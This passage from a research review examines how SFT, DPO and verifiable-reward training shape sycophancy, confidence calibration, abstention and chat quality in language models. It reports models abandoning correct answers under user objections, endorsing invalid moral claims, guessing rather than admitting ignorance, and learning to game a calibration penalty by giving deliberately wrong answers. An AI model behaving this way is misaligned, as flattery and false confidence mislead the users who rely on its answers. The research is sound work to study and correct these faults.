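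Real models changed in much the same way. Post-training increased the typical lead two- to twentyfold but improved accuracy much less, so models changed their answers less often without necessarily giving less weight to the user. This could explain why SycEval scores fall from base to SFT in all three of Yang's families. A lower score isn't always better, because a larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

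The base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons between kinds of suggestion and checked them across model lineages and datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the kind of suggestion that had more influence on the base model also had more influence on the released model. Post-training often made the difference larger.

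Models had already become more likely to give in to a bare objection by the end of SFT. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base, even on questions where the two had been equally certain. The released models abandoned more than half of the right answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in Olmo 2 the rate rose at every stage.

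This helps explain why base models do so badly on SycEval. Every SycEval objection includes a wrong answer, and half of them come before the question, so the test measures much of the deference base models already have.

### When DPO does make a model give in

Olmo 3's results are quite different on a test made only of objections. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 general-knowledge questions that every tested model answered correctly, and challenged each answer in 11 ways without naming an alternative. Olmo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the final stage. For Tülu 3, DPO lowered the rate slightly, which matches both other sets of measurements.

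DPO raises Olmo 3's sycophancy by 3.3 points on one test and by 20 on another. The tests differ in subject and reply length. SycEval's arguments are also so persuasive that Olmo 3 already gave in to 60% of them before DPO, which leaves less room to see a change than a gentler test would. Yang's conclusion that preference training is secondary therefore depends partly on the choice of test, at least for this model.

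Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the models that generated the DPO pairs. In about half of the pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO can teach any consistent difference between the two models' responses, including an unintended one.

When the researchers trained on these Qwen pairs alone, the model gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, making the small model's responses the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and responses were the same in both runs, so the direction of the preference caused the difference. They then trained 15 models on pairs from various writers. The log ratio of the two writers' own rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. When the researchers replaced Tülu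 3's DPO data with Qwen pairs, the resulting model was more than twice as likely to give in as its SFT checkpoint.

The preference pairs contain almost no visible sycophancy. Only 4% involve more than one turn, and just 11 examples have a user correcting a fact. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time, so someone reading the data would conclude that it rewards correcting the user. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made no real difference, so the signal for sycophancy seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

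Shapira and colleagues show how training amplifies a reward's tilt toward agreement, but Olmo 3 became much more likely to give in even though its DPO data had no such tilt. This is a serious problem for the simplest account of how preference rewards cause sycophancy. Developers who check their preference pairs for flattery could easily miss this kind of sycophancy, but they would find it by testing the models that write the pairs.

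### Scoring the training data for sycophancy

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the data. From 450 opinion items they extracted a sycophancy direction $\hat v$, which resembles a persona vector but contrasts each model's activations on the agreeing and the disagreeing answer. Each training example $x$ then received the score

$$s(x)=\big(\bar a(x)-\mu\big)\cdot\hat v,$$

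where $\bar a(x)$ is the average activation over the example's text and $\mu$ the average over the whole sample of training data. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than typical training data does.

| Model | Average score, SFT data | Average score, preference data | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 17 |
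| Tülu 3 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 7 |

The paper argues that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT, because average scores are similar and there is far more SFT data. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

This is weaker evidence than the behavioural tests because the score may reflect a pleasant style more than a habit of telling users what they want to hear. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school maths problems about invented people, such as a farmer called Mr Johnson who weighs his cattle. SmolLM3's consists of summaries, including one of a friendly work email. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words like "glad" and "fun". The direction also works poorly in Olmo 3, where adding it to the model's activations at the layer used for scoring raised judged sycophancy by only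 0.8 points, compared with 20 or more in the other two models.

Comparing volumes between SFT and DPO is also questionable. SFT teaches a model to imitate its examples, so their average level of sycophancy is relevant, but DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so one pair isn't equivalent to one SFT example. Preferred responses scored higher for sycophancy than rejected ones in all three families. But the difference was almost identical for Olmo 3 (0.020) and Tülu 3 (0.021), even though DPO raised Olmo 3's SycEval score and lowered Tülu 3's. The method also can't be applied to Olmo 3's final stage, because the developers released its prompts but no responses to score.

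### What people reward when they compare responses

None of these three families was trained on human votes during its preference stage. Language models wrote or judged the preference pairs for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and SmolLM3 used Tülu 3's pairs along with new ones from the same two Qwen models. Stage-by-stage scores can therefore show what DPO did to these models, but they are poor evidence about whether human preferences cause sycophancy.

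Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* audits human preferences directly, using samples from three datasets of human comparisons. A language model graded 41,783 instances in which a user made a claim, judging how far the response agreed and whether the claim deserved agreement. The model's grades matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time on 299 examples.

The overall margins in favour of agreement, from 1.5 to 10.6 points, include many ties. Among pairs that did differ, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The margins break down as follows:

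| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The worrying figure is the 23.4-point margin for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, since favouring agreement with valid claims is hardly a flaw. An invalid claim might be "I was right to ignore him for four days", and the voter may well be the person who made it and wants agreement. In the same dataset, the margin for agreement rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers pretended to be the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

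This is compatible with the older findings. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF also found only a modest advantage for responses that matched the user's beliefs. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in four datasets and found significantly more social sycophancy in the preferred ones, though the differences were again small. All three studies found a mild human preference for agreeable answers. Meta's audit adds that much of this preference is legitimate, and that the illegitimate part depends heavily on who votes and in what setting.

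Optimization can turn even a mild preference into a strong tendency, but Meta's researchers examined the votes without training a model on them. A developer would have good reason to expect more sycophancy from training on Chatbot Arena votes about personal disputes, but not from training on Community Alignment.

### Preferences inherited through imitation

Yang and colleagues raise a good objection to their own conclusion. Much of the SFT data for these models came from commercial assistants that had already gone through preference training. If those assistants had learned to flatter people, a new model could learn flattery by imitating them. The stage-by-stage scores would then show the flattery as an effect of SFT, even though it originally came from the human preferences used to train the earlier assistants.

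Some evidence makes this plausible. Engels and Nanda's team at DeepMind traced other unwanted traits in Gemini to the model that wrote its SFT responses. Blank and colleagues ran SFT on only the preferred responses from Olmo 3's DPO data. The model became more likely to abandon correct answers, although the responses contained no obvious examples of this. The increase was less than half of what DPO produced, so SFT seems to pass on this habit less efficiently. But SFT uses many more examples, which could make up for that.

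Even base models could inherit sycophancy. Olmo 3's training before SFT included the Tülu 3 SFT examples, rewritten as plain text. Its base checkpoint was therefore trained on many assistant replies, so the sycophancy it shows can't all be attributed to ordinary human writing.

As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored replies that people had written on Reddit. The replies scored lower on the sycophancy direction than either the SFT or the preference data, and those that Reddit users preferred scored only slightly higher than the others. This suggests that people have a weak preference for whatever the direction measures. It doesn't show whether models inherit sycophancy from people, because Reddit comments differ in style from an assistant's replies, and Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on them in this check.

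Alternatively, SFT may make models sycophantic no matter who writes the examples. The examples mostly show an assistant doing what a user asks, and a model could generalize from helpfulness to deference. Both explanations predict that sycophancy jumps at SFT, so testing more checkpoints from the same models won't distinguish between them.

An experiment with controlled teachers would test whether SFT passes on sycophancy from models trained on human preferences. Researchers would take a model saved just before and just after preference training on human votes, and have both versions answer the same SFT prompts. They would then train three copies of one base model: one on each version's answers, and a third on answers written by people. If the copy trained on the preference-trained version's answers was clearly more sycophantic than the other two, preferences would be entering through imitation.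 If all three were about equally sycophantic, the SFT format or the base model would be the better explanation. The base model's pretraining text would need to contain as little chatbot output as possible, which rules out Olmo 3's base model.

The experiment should also include larger models. Yang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Blank and colleagues found that larger models often give in to objections more. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that post-training still greatly increased the models' leads, but that part covered only claims in the prompt.

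Olmo 3's final stage needs a separate experiment, which is easier because its DPO checkpoint, data and code are public. One run would use only the prompts with correctness checks, and another would use the full mix. A third would keep the chat prompts but replace the judge's score with a simple check, such as whether the reply stays under a word limit. If agreement with opinions rose only in the full mix, the judge's score would be the cause. If it rose just as much in the run with correctness checks alone, verifiable rewards would have made the model more sycophantic without a preference reward.

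## Confidence, guessing and admitting ignorance

Even if correctness checks teach a model to guess, it won't necessarily become overconfident. A single training run can shift the model's abstention rate, its stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its answer's tokens in different directions, so measuring one doesn't show how the others changed.

### Abstention under a right-or-wrong score

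*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the guessing argument. It trained two small chat models with GRPO on factual questions, supplied five retrieved passages with each question, and told the models to say "I don't know" unless they were confident. Several runs differed only in how answers were scored. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The shares are calculated from the published precision and truthfulness figures.

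| Score used in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, prompt only | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

The model almost stopped abstaining when its answers were scored only as right or wrong. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer brought abstention back to 47%. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, that penalty makes abstaining the better choice when confidence is below 50%. Every training run used a verifiable reward, so the scoring rule explains the difference.

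CalibraRL, the method the researchers propose, sets the reward for abstaining on a question according to how many of the model's other answers to it are right. The reward is 0.44 if one is right and five are wrong, and −0.44 if five are right and one is wrong. The method also penalizes wrong answers more when the model gave their tokens a high probability.

The resulting model gives barely half as many right answers as the one trained on the right-or-wrong score. The paper's truthfulness measure doesn't show this drop because it counts every abstention as a success, so a model that never answered would score 100%. If we subtract wrong answers from right ones, CalibraRL and the simpler −1 penalty both score about 14 points, while training on the right-or-wrong score gives −1. Which model is best depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

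Training with a correctness reward can make models less likely to say "I don't know" when a question has no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition maths problems unsolvable, for instance by replacing the numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers". They then trained four small models on solvable problems with a correctness reward. Every prompt included the option to answer "I don't know", but all four models did so less often after training, on at most 2% of the unsolvable problems.

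When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward, three of the models refused unsolvable problems 73–90% of the time. The fourth, a 1.5B model specialized in maths, reached only 1%, perhaps because it refused too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce refusal. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by up to 5 points on the larger test sets, and by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

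The same models also refused far more unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable test questions were maths problems, so a model that had learned to refuse anything that didn't look like a normal maths problem would have scored just as well. Testing the claim requires factual questions that the models can answer.

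Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning can make it abstain less, as reinforcement learning can. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 32B Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered in a factual test. A version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 76, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the questions all the models attempted stayed at about 17%. They call this attempt inflation, because a model that answers more questions can seem to have improved when its accuracy hasn't. If the imitating model were also right on 17.5% of its roughly 2,400 new attempts, it would have added about 420 right answers and 2,000 wrong ones.

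Nearly all of that drop happened during imitation training. R1 had been trained at length on correctness checks, so its students may have inherited a habit of always answering, much as a model can inherit sycophancy from the assistant that wrote its examples. Alternatively, worked solutions from any source may teach a model to answer, because they nearly always end in an answer.

### Token probabilities

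Critics of RLVR might most readily quote a figure from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, for about 120 steps of GRPO on competition maths. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. The text ties these numbers to AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, but the results table lists them as averages over five benchmarks and shows a rise from 43.1 to 50.5 for AIME 2024 alone.

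This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ordinary calibration error, which also counts underconfidence, fell from 31.1 to 24.8 points. The overconfidence measure exceeds ordinary calibration error after training, which is impossible under the printed formulas, so the researchers must have computed that measure some other way.

A better reason for concern is that the model's confidence became a less reliable guide to which answers were right, even though the model was right more often. Before training, a right answer had about an 80% chance of getting a higher token probability than a wrong one. After training, the chance was 75%, where 50% would be no better than random.

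Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared SFT and GRPO on three Qwen3 models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about common sense and decisions about whether a prompt was safe. Confidence was the probability of the single token that names the choice. These are averages over the 12 combinations of model and test:

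| Training | Error rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 18.2 points |
| SFT | 16.8% | 6.3 points |
| GRPO, correctness only | 14.0% | 13.3 points |
| GRPO with a correction for confidence | 13.7% | 8.5 points |

A model that is always 100% sure has a calibration error equal to its error rate. Calibration error was close to the error rate both in the untrained models and in those trained with plain GRPO. GRPO therefore reduced calibration error only by reducing mistakes, and the models were as certain as before. On this evidence, RLVR does not correct the overconfidence the models already had.

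To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. In 95% to nearly 100% of responses, the final choice had a probability above 99%. GRPO can only favour some of a model's responses over others, and there were almost no unsure responses to favour. The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched to the new choice in 92–100% of cases and was still almost certain.

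The final token apparently just restates the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option rather than how likely that option is to be right. The comparison with SFT is also harder to interpret because the SFT models learned to choose without reasoning first. Their better calibration may come from the lack of reasoning rather than the kind of training.

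The correction in the last row of the table acts directly on the final token, which gives the model's choice. If the choice is right, training raises its probability. If it is wrong, training pushes the model toward equal probabilities for all the options. GRPO trains the rest of the response. The correction removed about a third of the calibration error left by plain GRPO without lowering average accuracy.

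### Stated confidence

A plain correctness check doesn't score how sure a model claims to be, so in theory RLVR should change stated confidence only as a side effect.

The measurements are mixed. In the run by Ma and colleagues, the calibration error of stated confidence fell from 43.5 to 37.2 points, and their measure of overconfidence also fell. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Calibration error fell on that task, but on six other datasets it rose from 40 to 46 points while accuracy hardly changed.

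That rise may not reflect real harm, because it depends on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. The untrained model gave its confidence as part of its response, while the trained one had to complete a sentence about its confidence after it had finished responding. When the researchers prompted the trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its error on the other datasets was 39 points, about the same as before training.

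Reasoning may even improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 cases. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct had a calibration error of 12.9 points, while the version trained to imitate R1's reasoning had an error of 4.2 points and almost the same accuracy.

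The researchers attribute better calibration to slow thinking, which means considering alternatives, checking and backtracking. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and got worse when they removed those passages. Ordinary chat models also improved when given examples of slow thinking to follow. Since imitation and even prompting produce the benefit, it doesn't seem to depend on the reward. The most direct evidence is Qwen3, where the same weights had a calibration error of 20.7 points with thinking off and 6.3 with it on. But the published tables give identical results for Qwen3's thinking mode and another model, QwQ, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

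Tu and colleagues tested the same pair, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and its R1-trained version, and found the opposite, with the error in stated confidence rising from 59.1 to 64.0 points. The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues note that the R1-trained model rarely states a confidence below 55%. This adds little error on TriviaQA, where the model is right 73% of the time, but leads to a large error on a test where it is right 17% of the time. A single calibration figure therefore can't be read as a fixed trait of the model, because it depends on the questions asked.

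A model's stated confidence can also become more accurate while the model abstains less. Between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the number of unanswered questions in the factual test fell from 480 to 81, and the error of stated confidence fell from 49.6 to 31.7 points. R1's training recipe changed too many things at once to attribute either result to one reward.

### What preference rewards do to confidence

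The best-known loss of calibration predates RLVR. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the pretrained model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was worse after post-training. People usually suspect RLHF, but OpenAI didn't separate its effect from that of the other training. In the same year, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence RLHF models state is better calibrated than their token probabilities. The GPT-4 result may therefore overstate the problem for users who simply ask such a model how sure it is.

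A plausible mechanism is that reward models tend to favour responses with high stated confidence, whatever their quality, as Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported in 2025. This bias is unsurprising, because a rater who can't check an answer has little reason to mark down a confident one. A rubric written to favour decisive answers can create the same bias, as Moonshot acknowledged of its criteria for Kimi K2.

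In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) deliberately tried to damage a model's calibration by training it to be sycophantic. Qwen3-8B was trained for 750 steps of GRPO with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and up to 0.5 extra for confident wording. On 1,000 exam questions, calibration error was 9.7 points for the untrained model and 10.3 for the sycophantic one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), meaning that chance alone would often produce one this large.

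The experiment doesn't show that preference rewards are harmless. Qwen3-8B already resisted the planted answers before training, correcting two of the three that Sahoo sampled, and 750 training steps may have been too few to change that. The reward also gave 0.2 for hedging, which worked against the bonus for confident wording. Most importantly, the test measured token probabilities, while the bonus was for confident wording, so a model could learn to write "definitely" everywhere without any change in the probabilities of options A to D. The reward was also a simplified substitute for approval and wasn't based on human judgements.

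The argument that preference rewards cause overconfidence relies on a believable mechanism and historical comparisons. A convincing test would be to train one model on real human comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the bias toward confident wording removed, then measure all three kinds of confidence in both.

### A reward for accurate confidence

The obvious repair is to score stated confidence as well as correctness. Damani and colleagues do this with RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

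$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

which is correctness minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. This squared gap is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 30% chance of being right, it scores 0.09 on average if it states 30% and −0.40 if it states 100%.

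The balance between the two parts is delicate. Here are the expected rewards for a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right:

| Scoring rule | Best answer, state 30% | Best answer, state 100% | Deliberately wrong answer, state 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| RLCR | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0 |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | −0.12 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Penalty only | −0.21 | −0.70 | 0 |

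In the last two rows, the best strategy is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and say that it is wrong, which makes the model perfectly calibrated but useless.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that small models do learn to give up in this way. With the penalty alone, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. With the penalty doubled, giving up earns more reward than trying whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, and the model gave up selectively. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions, against 63% with a correctness-only reward, and 10% on hard ones, against 21%. On one difficult maths set, it gave up altogether.

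RLCR is also closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers, which makes answering worthwhile only above confidence $t$. Imagine grading one answer under every threshold from 0 to 1, and counting it as an abstention wherever the threshold is above the stated confidence. If each threshold has weight $2(1-t)$, the total for a right answer is

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2,$$

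and for a wrong one

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2.$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Stating 30% confidence amounts to answering under every threshold below 30% and abstaining under the rest. Tan and colleagues prove that any reward that encourages accurate confidence without giving the model a reason to answer wrongly has this form. The weights can differ, and the reward may include a fixed bonus for correct answers.

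However, RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. A refusal counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence and earns 0, while even an unlikely guess earns slightly more on average if its stated confidence is accurate. The trained model should therefore keep guessing and label its guesses as guesses. A developer who wants refusals has to reward them separately or hide answers whose stated confidence falls below some threshold.

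### How well the repair works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, many of which were missing a paragraph needed to answer them. The table gives accuracy, with the calibration error of stated confidence in brackets.

| Training | HotpotQA | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% (53 points) | 53.3% (40 points) |
| Correctness only | 63.0% (37 points) | 53.9% (46 points) |
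| Correctness only, prompted to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% (34 points) | 52.6% (39 points) |
| Correctness only, with a separate model to predict errors | 63.0% (7 points) | 53.9% (24 points) |
| RLCR, without the analysis | 61.7% (9 points) | 56.5% (26 points) |
| RLCR | 62.1% (3 points) | 56.2% (21 points) |

Changing the score helped far more than changing the prompt. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA by 3 points, while RLCR reduced it by 28 even without that analysis. A second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes did nearly as well as RLCR, but this requires running two models. After training on maths, the error was also lower with RLCR, at 10 points compared with 26 under correctness alone.

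The benefit carries over only partly to other datasets. The error there is 21 points, which is about half that of the untrained model but still large. For example, a model that gives 80% confidence and is right 59% of the time has an error of 21 points. All of these tests also used short questions with definite answers, and the model always had to give a number. Whether RLCR changes how certain a model sounds in ordinary conversation is untested.

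Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model loses when it is also trained for calibration. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict, because strengthening a model's right answers also tends to raise its confidence, whereas calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. In their maths tests, RLCR averaged 56.5% and plain GRPO 60.4%. But the plain GRPO model scored only 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so much of the gap may come from the format. On AIME 2024, the gap was still 7 points when both models stated their confidence. Tan and colleagues found differences of about 2 points at most with their 3B model. The loss is probably small in general, and possibly larger on very hard problems.

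Ma and colleagues propose to avoid this problem by scoring the two parts of a response separately. Solution tokens get an advantage based on whether the answer is correct. Confidence tokens get an advantage based on how close the stated confidence is to a target, which combines the answer's own correctness with the whole group's success rate. In their tests, this method matched plain GRPO's accuracy, at 60.8%, with a calibration error of 12.8 points.

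A scoring rule can also favor cautious or bold statements of confidence. Under RLCR, a model with a 50% chance of being correct loses an average of 0.04 by stating either 70% or 30% instead of 50%. Tan and colleagues built rules that penalize overstatement and understatement unequally. Under their most cautious rule, the same model loses 0.055 by stating 70% and 0.032 by stating 30%. They trained three small models with rules ranging from bold to cautious, and the models' stated confidence generally shifted in the direction each rule favored. Training on correctness alone left the models most overconfident because, although it doesn't reward overstatement, it doesn't correct the overconfidence that models start with.

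### Changing the ratio or changing the score

None of these experiments varied the balance of verifiable and preference rewards and then measured confidence, but they show how much can change while the reward stays entirely verifiable. Abstention rose from almost nothing to 47% when wrong answers lost a point, and calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 37 points to 3 when the score included confidence. Adding unsolvable problems changed the mix of prompts, but it worked because it made "I don't know" a correct answer.

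A short calculation suggests why the ratio alone may do little. Suppose a response gets both a correctness score and a preference score, and going from 0% to 100% stated confidence adds 0.2 to the preference score. If the correctness part has weight $w$ and uses RLCR, the best stated confidence is

$$q=p+\frac{0.2\,(1-w)}{2w},$$

up to a maximum of 1. If the correctness part is a plain check, nothing opposes the preference for confidence, so the best choice is always 100%. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right:

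| Weight on correctness | Best stated confidence, plain check | Best stated confidence, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 31% |
| 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 20% | 100% | 70% |

When the correctness reward only checks whether an answer is right, shifting weight from preference to correctness slows the model's drift toward overconfidence, but the model still ends up at 100% confidence. A penalty for moving away from the original model would stop it short of 100%, and the ratio of the two rewards would then affect how confident it became. The ratio matters a great deal with RLCR, which also scores the model's stated confidence. A developer worried about overconfidence should therefore change how answers are scored first, then tune the ratio.

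If each prompt gets only one kind of reward, as in DeepSeek-R1's recipe, RLCR could score the maths prompts, but a reward model that may favour confident wording would still score the chat prompts. Accurate confidence learned on maths would then have to carry over to conversation despite that possible bias. It would be more direct to also change the preference score, by training the reward model on comparisons in which a confident mistake loses to a hedged one.

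## Tone and conversational quality when the mix changes

If an RLHF model is better to talk to than an RLVR model, either the reward or the prompts could be the reason. Yin and colleagues varied the reward and the prompts independently to separate their effects.

### Varying prompts and rewards separately

Most runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model. Each run used 5,000 prompts and 60 iterations, with 1,024 responses per iteration. Every run used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that compares each response's score with a prediction from a second network instead of a group average. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many subjects with reference answers, or ordinary chat requests. A verifier or a reward model scored the responses.

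The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended replies. In both tests, a judge model compares each reply with one from an older version of GPT-4.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
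| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Verifier for maths, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The training recipe hardly affects maths scores but greatly affects conversational scores. The AlpacaEval score is 31.3 points higher after training on chat prompts with a reward model than after training on maths prompts with a verifier. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on maths prompts adds 4.4 points, and then switching to chat prompts adds the other 26.9. The same change of reward adds more on the broader questions, 12.7 points, probably because they leave more room for good and bad explanations of the same answer. No run could combine chat prompts with a verifier.

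Training with a verifier also seems to improve conversation, raising the score from 4.3 to 29.9. Much of that gain probably comes from learning to finish a reply. The base model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% for the model trained on maths with a verifier. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct already behaves like an assistant, and training it on maths with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3. Training it on chat with a reward model raised the score to 35.1.

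### Share of chat or amount of chat

Halving the share of chat prompts also halves the amount of chat training. The chat-only run produced 61,440 chat responses, and each half-and-half run produced 30,720. Yin and colleagues also trained a model on 3,000 chat prompts for 30 iterations, which also produced 30,720 responses. That model scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval, and the mixed-reward run scored 46.5. On this comparison, the mixed model scored lower than the chat-only one because it had less chat training, not because the maths prompts harmed its conversation.

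Using the reward model for both maths and chat gave a higher AlpacaEval score than using the verifier for maths, 54.0 against 46.5. The cause isn't certain, because the mixed-reward run also divided its chat scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, which changed how much chat counted. The evidence for the verifier's apparent advantage in maths is weaker still, because a second run using only the reward model reached 80.6 on MATH500, against 81.0 with the verifier. The researchers trained no other version twice.

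### Which reward comes first

Yin and colleagues also applied the two rewards in sequence, with a full 60 iterations for each stage:

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Many subjects, verifier | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Maths, verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
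| Chat, reward model | Many subjects, verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Starting with maths and the verifier gives the best maths score of any 4B run. But these models had twice as much training as the single-stage ones, so the order may not fully explain the result.

The model that finished with maths training scored higher on AlpacaEval than the one that finished with chat training, 52.2 against 48.8. Maths training after chat did lower the score from 61.2 to 52.2, and may have undone some of the effect of the chat training, but Arena-Hard rose slightly over the same stage, from 79.4 to 80.2. The 61.2 may also be unusually high, since the same chat training with two smaller reward models reached only 54.0 and 53.5. These results give little support to the common practice of putting preference training last, at least as a way to improve conversation.

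### Length, style and the judge

After chat training with the reward model, the model scored 77.0 on the version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting, against 62.8 for the maths-trained model. The discount matters because preference training could win comparisons just by making replies longer. The median AlpacaEval reply was 729 tokens after chat training with the reward model, against 434–440 after training with a verifier. AlpacaEval's score also corrects for length.

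The choice of judge affects the size of the gap but not its direction. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the main results, in which the chat-trained model led the maths-trained one by 31 points on AlpacaEval and 15 on Arena-Hard. When Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudged three of the runs, those leads shrank to 13 and 8 points. The researchers didn't repeat this check for the mixed or sequential runs, where the differences are smaller and a change of judge could more easily reverse them.

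The reward model and both judges are language models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf judges underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. If the reward model and the judges share that bias, training can raise win rates without producing replies that a careful reader would prefer.

Win rates also don't measure warmth, honesty or sycophancy, and Yin and colleagues tested none of these. A judge comparing two replies to the woman whose boyfriend missed her birthday dinner might choose the kinder one, the more thorough one or the one that takes her side, and each choice would count as the same win. The largest group of chat prompts, at 24%, concerned technology and computing rather than personal problems like hers.

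### Training a model to be warm

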